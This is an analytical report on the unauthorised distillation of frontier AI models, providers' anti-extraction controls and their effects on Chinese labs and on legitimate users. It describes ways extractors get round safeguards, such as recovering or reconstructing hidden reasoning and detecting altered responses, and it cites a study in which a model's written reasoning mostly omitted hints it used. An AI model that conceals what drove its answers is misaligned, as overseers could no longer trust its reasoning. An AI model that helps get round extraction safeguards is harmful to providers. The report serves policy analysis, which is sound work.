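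Researchers also disagree about how closely a distilled model can match the original. The White House said in April that models built by unauthorised distillation don't reproduce the original's full performance, though they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responds that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert recalls that one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models once outperformed the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

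The evidence supports a real but partial contribution. It is probably largest when a developer wants a particular ability that it has no established way to train, because Lambert expects distillation to produce "massive performance boosts" in that case.

### How much data is enough

Some early results needed little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to The Straits Times.

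DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, which is 4 billion tokens at about 5,000 tokens per example. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported at the time that fewer than a million samples could drastically improve a smaller model, which technologists took as a sign that distillation would be hard to block.

These student models could learn from so little data partly because they were already capable. Qwen2.5-72B had trained on a vast amount of text, including mathematics, before it trained on any of o1's answers. A small dataset can teach such a model to use its existing knowledge in a new way, for instance by working through a problem in steps, but is much less likely to teach it a broad range of skills it lacks.

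More recent measurements are also narrow. In Diao and colleagues' experiment, for example, a small Llama model improved at school maths after training on roughly 75,000 answers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a student model near the frontier learning to carry out long programming tasks, the capability Anthropic says Alibaba wanted.

Developers probably need much more data for that purpose. Toner told the Senate that the volume of high-quality data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, contained 20 billion tokens, and he says ten times as much would have been very reasonable. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

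A developer trying to keep up with the frontier also needs new data regularly. Answers collected in 2025 remain useful for the skills they cover, but they don't cover anything models learned to do in 2026. Cutting off new data therefore affects this developer more than one that wants a cheap model for a fixed task, such as sorting customer complaints.

### What Anthropic counted

In February, OpenAI told a House committee that distillation had persisted and become more sophisticated despite the company's efforts to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Anthropic was much more optimistic in October, writing in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence suggests" its new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The methods include restrictions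 on moving reasoning traces, classifiers and faster bans.

The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. This measure is narrower than the phrase "data harvested" implies, because it counts text from Claude's hidden reasoning but leaves out finished answers, computer code and grades.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic focused on reasoning because it considers reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillation. A large fall in reasoning tokens would therefore matter, but it can't be compared directly with the earlier counts of exchanges. For example, a hypothetical extractor sends a million requests in each period, and each request produces 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 2,000-token answer.

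| | Before the new controls | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 1 million | 1 million |
| Exchanges in which the extractor recovers the reasoning | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Reasoning tokens obtained | 5 billion | 50 million |
| Answer tokens obtained | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Total tokens obtained | 7 billion | 2.05 billion |

Reasoning tokens fall by 99% and total tokens by 71%, but the number of exchanges doesn't change, so an extractor that wanted only the answers would have lost nothing.

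KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the reported 90–99% reduction in attacks comes from Anthropic's own measurements, covers only its own platform and has had no independent audit. Even an honest provider can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose extractors used to obtain 100 billion reasoning tokens, of which the provider detected 80 billion. If they now obtain 30 billion by less obvious methods and the provider detects 2 billion, it would report a fall of 97.5%, although the true fall was 70%.

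According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI has reported that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. These figures measure how well the safeguards resist particular testers, so they don't depend on OpenAI finding real extractors. But real extractors may try things that the testers didn't.

The best outside evidence that the controls reduce extraction comes from employees of Chinese AI companies, the people the controls are meant to stop. According to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, they told The Information that distillation which fully exposes the reasoning of the best American models is becoming almost impossible. They also described models that give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. The employees are anonymous, but they agree with Anthropic and OpenAI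 that distillation is getting harder, and they have no obvious reason to flatter either company.

The improvement may not last. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards", according to ChinaTalk. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

### What remains after a cut of 99%

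How much data an extractor still gets after a given percentage cut depends on the starting amount. Lambert's estimate of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns gives a rough sense of scale. A 90% cut would leave 15 billion to 40 billion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion to 4 billion, and DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 4 billion.

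This comparison is only an illustration. Lambert estimated the full content of the exchanges, so the number of reasoning tokens was smaller. Several developers would also have to share whatever is left. But Anthropic later attributed far more exchanges to Chinese developers than Lambert's estimate covered. The tenfold difference between the ends of Anthropic's range matters because 90% could leave enough for a broad fine-tuning dataset, while 99% might leave enough only for a few selected skills.

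An extractor can also respond by sending more requests. Researchers told 36Kr that getting usable data now takes up to ten attempts, and CafeF adds that developers still have to filter and clean the results. At ten attempts per usable example, an extractor that sends the same number of requests as before gets 90% less data, which happens to match the lower end of Anthropic's range. To get as much data as before, it would have to send ten times as many requests and pay ten times as much.

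A wealthy developer could afford to make ten attempts at each response. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens cost $80,000, and ten attempts at each response would raise that to $800,000. For 150 billion tokens, the cost would rise from $3 million to $30 million. These figures exclude input tokens, lost accounts and the staff who clean the data. Detection may limit the developer more than money does, because ten times as many requests give the provider ten times as many chances to notice the campaign.

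A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that extraction is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query. A team can keep a good answer, translate it, vary the question and use the results to train several models. The provider's controls don't affect data that a developer has already stored, so a fall in extraction this autumn may take months to affect new models.

### What collectors can use instead

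A model's visible work is the closest substitute for its hidden reasoning. When a developer uses Claude for programming, the response must show which files to edit and which tests to run, because the developer's own computer carries out those steps. ChinaTalk points out that a student model can train on this sequence of actions and then improve through reinforcement learning, with the tests checking its code. Hiding the reasoning protects much more when the visible answer is a single number, as in a mathematics problem.

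A developer can also try to rebuild the missing reasoning. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to write a plausible trace from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. A reconstructed trace can be useful even if it doesn't match what the teacher model wrote. According to SBS, Chinese companies have also tried asking an American model to find faults in their own model's answers and suggest corrections, which requires no access to hidden reasoning.

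Extractors can move to other companies' models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to obtain, according to The Business Times. Google and Meta did not immediately respond. If the account is right, Anthropic's figure could be accurate even if total extraction from American companies fell by much less. How much Moonshot lost would depend on how far Google's and Meta's models lag behind Claude and GPT in the skills it wants.

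Buying conversations from resellers avoids the providers' controls on new accounts. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, expects US government action against these resellers to have a limited impact. The transcripts are less useful than they used to be, because customers now mostly receive a summary or an encrypted copy of the reasoning, but they still contain real questions, finished answers and the steps of programming jobs.

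Open-weight models offer a lawful alternative. Developers can read their full reasoning traces, and many have licenses that permit distillation. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. However, an open-weight teacher is usually less capable than the best closed models, so it can help a weaker developer catch up with Moonshot but won't help Moonshot catch up with Anthropic.

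The two routes are linked, though, because if one Chinese developer extracts a new skill from Claude and publishes its model's weights, every other developer can learn that skill from the published model without querying Claude. Anthropic would have to stop the first developer to keep the skill from the others.

Companies can also pay people to produce the data. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are recruiting specialists to write questions and training material in fields such as medicine, law, finance and manufacturing, according to CafeF. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the main reason some laboratories distil without permission is to fix a shortage of data quickly. Experts can also supply data, but they are slower and more expensive, and they can't write billions of tokens. However, their work can go beyond what any existing model can produce, so a developer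 forced to hire them might gain a more independent source of progress.

None of these substitutes seems as good as cheap access to Claude's full reasoning, but several are good enough that losing that access will probably delay a developer rather than stop it. Programming accounted for much of the reported extraction, and it is one of the skills where visible work is most useful.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

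In late November 2026, Reuters reported the first specific signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development too, but did not say by how much.

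These accounts are valuable because they link the controls to a particular outcome, but the evidence is thin. The claim about what caused Z.ai's delay comes from one anonymous person, who said the controls were "partly" responsible, and developers often miss planned release dates for ordinary technical reasons. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing model that Z.ai used for GLM-5.4, which it released in November. An increase of that size could have caused delays even without Anthropic's controls.

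The US licensing rule for overseas data centres makes the delays harder to interpret. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, three days before it took effect, and set the threshold at roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

Z.ai was planning a November release, so it must have been well into its work on GLM-5.5 before the department announced the rule. The rule can therefore explain little of the existing delay, although Z.ai may have had other problems obtaining chips. Reuters' source treated the rule as a further threat that could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

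Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The company prefers overseas suppliers, and Reuters' source said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. This estimate concerns computing power rather than distillation, and nobody has published a similar figure for the safeguards alone.

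Later reports do not clearly separate the effects of the safeguards from those of reduced chip access. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* attributes Z.ai's delay to reduced access to advanced chips and cites Reuters, but Reuters' source had also blamed the safeguards. According to SBS, a researcher at a large Chinese company told The Information "we're finished", but the article was about both pressures.

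Limits on distillation and the new rule on renting chips also reinforce each other. Distillation lets a developer use answers generated on an American company's chips, which is why Lambert calls it a shortcut to more computing power. A developer that loses access to those answers needs more chips to generate its own data, and the new rule makes chips harder to rent. Some of the delay may therefore result from the two measures together, and that part could not be divided between them.

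### The nine-month estimate

According to a source cited by The Information and relayed by SBS, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that their models are three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to about nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. Anthropic doesn't claim to have done that, so the estimate is a forecast for a harsher situation than the present one.

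It implies that distillation is worth about three to six months to DeepSeek, somewhat less than the 6.5 months IFP estimates for Chinese developers generally. The two estimates agree reasonably well given how little data there is, but one is a second-hand report of an internal guess, and the other comes from a model with uncertain inputs.

"Months behind" can have two meanings. The usual figure, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is how long ago the best model was at the follower's present level. The other is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. DeepSeek could be six months behind by the first measure but need a year to catch up if it is short of chips.

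The backward-looking gap also changes in jumps. Between a developer's releases, its gap grows by about a month every month as long as its competitors keep improving. A three-month delay to GLM-5.5 would therefore widen Z.ai's measured gap, whatever caused the delay.

Even a gap of nine months would not be clear evidence that the controls had worked, because Chinese models have been further behind than that before, when providers' controls were much weaker. Epoch AI put their average lag at seven months, with a range from four to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed by an average of only four months since January 2026.

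Recent benchmark scores conflict on how far Chinese models trail US ones. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of reasoning tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that this gap was a record low. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on another index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

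These figures are not evidence of a collapse in the two months after the controls took effect. They come from different tests, the second index had recently changed its methods in a way that lowered some Chinese scores, and Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime. Benchmark scores alone also can't separate a developer's own progress from what it gained by distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, makes this point about the earlier period when Chinese models were catching up.

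### What an independent test would measure

An auditor with access to a provider's records could start by counting exchanges, answer tokens and reasoning tokens separately for each suspected operator, before and after the controls changed. That would show whether extractors were getting less data or had switched from collecting reasoning to collecting answers.

The auditor could secretly run its own extraction accounts to estimate how many such accounts the provider misses. If it opened 200 and the provider found 120, the provider would be missing about 40% of them, and the auditor could adjust the count to reflect that. The adjustment would be less reliable the less closely the auditor's accounts resembled those in a real campaign.

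Anthropic at first applied its check on edited conversations only to new accounts, so an auditor could also compare extraction from accounts opened just before and just after the 31 August cut-off. But extractors had an obvious reason to move to older accounts, so a fall in extraction from new accounts would overstate the benefit unless the auditor counted both groups together.

The most informative experiment would train student models on extracted data. With the providers' permission, a test team could spend the same amount, say $500,000, collecting data under the August 2026 controls and again under the present ones. It would train identical models on the two datasets and compare them on tests that neither had seen. A third copy, trained with the same budget on data from an open-weight teacher, would show whether the data that can still be extracted is any better than this lawful substitute.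 The results would measure the controls' effect on capability, which counts of tokens and accounts can't do.

Outsiders without access to the records could compare Chinese models' progress in different skills. The new controls mainly protect hidden reasoning, so they should slow progress more in subjects where the visible answer reveals little, such as competition mathematics, than in programming, where the steps remain visible. A shortage of chips should slow progress in both. If the models fell behind in mathematics but not in programming, that would suggest the controls had an effect, although a developer might also have chosen to spend its scarce chips on programming. The comparison would have to continue well into 2027, because models released before then may still be trained on data that their developers collected before September.

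## Costs to legitimate users and to openness

Most people affected by these controls have never tried to copy a model. A subscriber can lose an account because it resembles a reseller's, and an academic running a large test can look like someone collecting training data. Providers publish little about how often this happens, so the evidence is mainly a few totals from Anthropic and complaints from individuals.

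### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Both totals cover every kind of violation and don't show how many bans were for extraction.

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans:

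398,000 appeals ÷ 11.4 million bans ≈ 3.5%

42,000 overturned ÷ 398,000 appeals ≈ 10.6%

42,000 overturned ÷ 11.4 million bans ≈ 0.37%

The true error rate is probably above 0.37%, because some people who lose an account by mistake don't appeal, and reviewers can uphold a mistaken ban. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That figure is almost certainly too high, since spammers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal. An outside reviewer could narrow the range by checking a random sample of unappealed bans.

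AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* describes its author's failed appeal against an account ban. He paid with his own Uzbek bank card and always connected through the same Finnish network address, and Anthropic supports both countries. On the night of 1 October, Anthropic froze his account for "unusual activity" and cancelled his subscription. It told him to expect an answer to his appeal within ten days, then rejected it in less than three and called the decision final. He writes that he "formally" connected from a supported country, which suggests he was somewhere else, so the ban may have been correct. But Anthropic never told him what activity was unusual, so he had to guess what to contest.

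The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain suspensions and handle complaints about them. Anthropic publishes reports under the act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai.

Appeals matter more when bans are fast. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes closes linked accounts less than two hours after an extraction campaign starts. Acting this quickly limits how much the extractor collects, but it leaves little time to check whether some of the accounts belong to legitimate users, such as students in a programming class.

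### What 0.1% means for honest customers

Anthropic's claimed false positive rate of less than 0.1% allows for up to 1,000 wrongful blocks per million legitimate requests. The effect on customers depends on how these errors are distributed. Suppose 10,000 customers send 100 requests each (invented numbers):

| Distribution of 1,000 wrongful blocks | Customers affected | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
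| Random | About 950 | One request in 100 |
| Concentrated on one kind of work | 20 | 50 requests in 100 |

Customers can rephrase a single request that is wrongly blocked, but they can't really use a service that blocks half of their requests. Such blocks could disrupt teaching, for example. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has blocked attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language. A teacher who asks Claude to explain in Spanish how it solved an equation might use similar words and be blocked too.

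Customers may also be charged for a request that is blocked by mistake, even though they receive no answer, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. For most customers the interruption is worse than the charge, especially if it stops an automated job overnight. Anthropic could afford to refund these charges, but it would first have to work out which blocks were mistakes.

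### People with the wrong papers or address

Identity checks are hardest on people who lack an accepted ID. OpenAI's 2025 rule required an ID from a supported country, so an Iranian student in Toronto would have needed a Canadian one, which a newcomer may not have. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

People who do have identity documents take a risk by handing them over. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. Anthropic uses a different contractor, but any collection of passports and selfies attracts thieves, and victims can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password.

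Users in excluded countries may lose access even if they hold a genuine passport. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic began closing Russian users' accounts in large numbers on 1 October 2026. Some of these users paid $200 a month and had connected through the same foreign address for over a year. Users in Hong Kong reported similar closures the same day. Anthropic let them either appeal or download their conversations before deleting the account.

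The users whose accounts were closed had broken a published rule, so most of the closures were probably not mistakes. But the rule takes a programming tool away from people in Moscow and Hong Kong who have no plans to train a model. These people often connect through rented servers and pay with foreign cards, as resellers do, so the two groups are hard to tell apart.

The exclusion may even help extractors, because some users who lose their accounts will turn to proxy resellers and add to the ordinary traffic that hides extraction. Inc. Russia reports that many Russian users are moving to OpenAI subscriptions, although OpenAI doesn't support Russia either.

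### Developers who work on AI

Anthropic's restriction on editing earlier context applied first to new accounts, so for a time a start-up founded in September had less freedom than an established competitor using the same model.

Account controls can also affect developers who train their own models. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a complaint by Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He says he used an open model to generate training examples, and Claude only to submit the jobs and analyse the results. According to Shao, Anthropic's system treated this as training a competitor, moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work on fine-tuning.

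Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared, and one student's complaint doesn't support its headline about mass blocking. Hong Kong is also an unsupported region, so Anthropic could have excluded him for his location alone. If his description is accurate, though, the training examples came from the open model, and Claude only helped run the experiment. To enforce its ban on building competing products, Anthropic has to judge what its customers are building, and a student's experiment can look like a competitor's early work.

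### Researchers and safe harbours

A thorough evaluation of a model can involve as many requests as an extraction campaign. If a university team asks 5,000 questions ten times each under three settings, it sends 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The requests are also concentrated in a few subjects and repetitive, because the team needs to measure how much the answers vary. If the provider has altered the answers it sends the team, the team may publish a score for a model that most customers never use.

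Hidden reasoning traces are another obstacle for outside researchers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Outsiders can't properly repeat this experiment on a model that shows them only a summary, because the summary may leave out a mention that was in the full reasoning.

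*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues published in 2024, proposes two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who study its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for that research. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

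The technical commitment is harder to keep, because the company has to recognise researchers before its automated systems ban them. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, so that a company can't choose its own critics. They also suggest a transparent appeals process for researchers whose accounts the company closes.

US law offers researchers partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

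The companies have offered something narrower than Longpre's proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosure policies that promise not to take legal action over security research that follows set rules. Both have also given selected researchers free API credits, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's programme. At Opus 5.5's list price, $1,000 buys 50 million output tokens. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the 150,000 requests above would produce 300 million tokens and cost $6,000. Credits reduce the researcher's bill but don't guarantee that the account will stay open during the experiment.

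Companies have reason to be careful, because extractors would also apply for a safe harbour, just as people have exploited existing programmes for security researchers. Vetting by universities would exclude some impostors, and a fixed quota for each project would limit how much the rest could collect. Researchers who need full reasoning traces could send their analysis code to a secure computer run by the provider or a third party and receive only the statistics. National statistics offices give researchers access to confidential census records in a similar way. Other scientists, however, could not freely inspect the raw answers.

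### What providers learn about their users

Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which showed how much a provider can learn about people who never meant to identify themselves. Anthropic also described some requests from DeepSeek's accounts for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

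Honest customers leave the same kinds of records. A journalist investigating an AI company might use its model to organise her notes, and a drug company's questions might reveal which disease it plans to work on. Some customers also compete with their provider. A start-up that builds a programming tool with Claude reveals its plans in detail to Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

The defence is that a provider can't investigate fraud without looking at accounts, and that people who hide behind false names have a weak claim to anonymity. Anthropic has also promised its business customers confidentiality, but those customers can't check who inside the company reads their records. A provider could keep its investigators separate from its product teams, log every search for a customer's identity and let an outside auditor inspect the log. These steps would not interfere much with an investigation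 of 5,000 linked accounts.

### Secretly altered answers

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict some AI development without telling the users affected. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the 319-page safety document for Fable 5 disclosed that a less capable model could answer instead when someone used Fable 5 to develop an advanced AI system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised the day after the release. It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal.

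The main argument for keeping altered responses secret is that a warning would also help extractors. According to OffSeq, the agencies' September advisory recommends altering responses to raise the cost of malicious distillation. CyberInsider reports that the advisory also describes collectors running quality checks to detect when a provider has degraded or altered its responses. A visible notice would save collectors the expense of those checks and show them which accounts to abandon.

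But the checks also mean that secrecy works better against honest users than against extractors. A company that collects a million answers can test some of them, while a person with one question about a medicine has to trust the answer or look for another source. She also can't appeal, because she doesn't know that anything happened.

The harm from secretly altering an answer depends on the alteration. A weaker model's answer contains no deliberate errors, whereas an error planted in an engineering calculation could injure someone. Secret changes would be easier to defend if a provider limited them to accounts that several kinds of evidence tied to extraction, never inserted false information, and told all other users when it downgraded their requests.

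### Revenue from blocked traffic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti calculated that this was $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*.

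Anthropic received this money before it restricted or closed the accounts, so the figure measures what it earned from rule-breakers and is only a rough guide to what it will now lose. The company expects rule-breakers' share of revenue to fall because it tightened enforcement in August and September. It warned investors that this could slow revenue growth, though some of the customers may return through replacement accounts. The estimate is more credible than a figure in a blog post because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

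Extraction probably accounts for only part of the total, which also includes unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries. According to The Tribune, Anthropic describes the revenue it turned away from malicious networks as significant. Even 5 trillion tokens would have brought in at most $100 million at Opus 5.5's list prices, far below $1.66 billion, which suggests that most rule-breakers simply wanted to use Claude. The comparison is loose because one figure covers traffic that Anthropic refused and the other traffic that it served.

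The prospectus also shows that a provider has a short-term financial incentive to detect extraction slowly, because the provider earns money from an extractor until it closes the account.

### The competition objection

AI companies' bans on using their models to develop competing ones raise the concern that established companies will gain an advantage over newcomers. Developers use models to write code, prepare data and analyse experiments, so a company that can't use the best models to develop its own starts with worse tools than its established rivals, which can use their own models for this work. A maker of machine tools would have a similar advantage if it barred its customers from making machine tools, though AI models have more general uses.

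The bans could also cover more customers as providers enter new markets. A customer that builds a legal research service doesn't compete with a provider that sells only a chatbot, but it may once the provider launches a legal product. Anthropic told Fortune that its restriction is standard across the industry, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is a poor answer to the competition objection, because it means a customer who dislikes Anthropic's ban will find a similar one at OpenAI or Google.

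Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule during the dispute over Fable 5. He argued that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He intended this to slow the frontier's advance. The rule would also help competitors catch up, but it would give the leading laboratory less reason to build the next model.

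The companies reply that investors would have less reason to fund a frontier model if a competitor could use its cheaply bought answers to build an equal product. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop, while enough of its answers to train a small student model might cost about $80,000.

This argument is weaker if distillation saves a competitor only a few months, as the available estimates suggest, because it then does less damage to the original developer's returns. The Vedomosti figures imply that Anthropic took in about $33 billion during nine months in which, by its own account, extractors were very active. Extraction therefore did not prevent the company from earning a great deal, although nobody knows how much it would have earned otherwise.

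Anthropic also gives security reasons for its restrictions. It told Fortune that it doesn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips, and it has warned that distilled models lack adequate safeguards. These reasons support limits on particular customers and dangerous abilities, but they don't explain why a British company with strong safeguards should be barred from using Claude to build a rival writing assistant.

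A narrower ban could partly address the objection. A provider might prohibit large-scale training on a model's answers only for the first year after the model's release. That would protect the model while it is most valuable, although competitors would still gain something from the older answers.

Competition law may not force such a change. US courts rarely require a company to help its rivals, and a plaintiff would have to show that the provider had market power. That is difficult while several companies sell frontier models and developers can download open-weight ones. The objection would be stronger if one company pulled far ahead or the open-weight alternatives disappeared.

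### The charge of inconsistency

Shao accused Anthropic of double standards because AI companies train on huge collections of other people's work while restricting what others may do with their models. KultureGeek made the same criticism and cited the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

The companies can answer that the two cases differ in law. An extractor with an account has promised not to train a competitor, while people who buy novels usually promise nothing about how they will use them. The purpose of the copying also matters. Anthropic won its fair-use argument over books, but in 2025 another federal judge rejected that defence for Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. A student model that competes with its teacher looks more like Ross's product than like a chatbot trained on novels.

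The argument about promises is less convincing for material from websites, because many websites have their own terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had collected Reddit users' posts in breach of the site's user agreement. Anthropic disputes the claims. If a website's terms don't bind an AI company that collects its pages, the company will struggle to explain why its own terms should bind others.

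The companies' inconsistency doesn't make fraudulent accounts acceptable, since both practices could be wrong. But the inconsistency weakens any request for the government to protect model outputs more strongly than it protects the books and posts used to train the models. A consistent policy would cover both, for example by requiring payment or permission to use either.

### Cheap open-weight models

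The public can benefit from a distilled model even if its developer broke another company's rules to make it. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a provider, and a start-up can adapt one without asking permission. Researchers can read the model's full reasoning and repeat an experiment years later.

Open weights also spread whatever dangers a model has, and a developer that later finds a serious one can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from distilled models multiplies when their developers release them openly. Its main example now is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and it says Zhipu distilled cyber capabilities from American models while developing the model. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to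 build complete software exploits.

It is hard to say how much of the benefit or the danger comes from distillation. If distillation brings Chinese models forward by three to six months, stopping it would mostly delay them by about that long. Hospitals and start-ups would wait longer for a cheap model of a given quality, and software companies would have more time to fix the flaws the model could help attackers exploit. A delay of a few months matters much more for a model that can write working exploits than for one that summarises letters.

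Licensed distillation could preserve some of the benefit. A provider could let selected developers train open models on its answers in ordinary subjects, provided they exclude cyberattacks and biology and test the models before release. This would not satisfy people who want open models to match frontier models in everything. Anthropic's research suggests that dangerous abilities can transfer through exchanges on unrelated subjects, so the tests would be needed even with those topics excluded from the training data.
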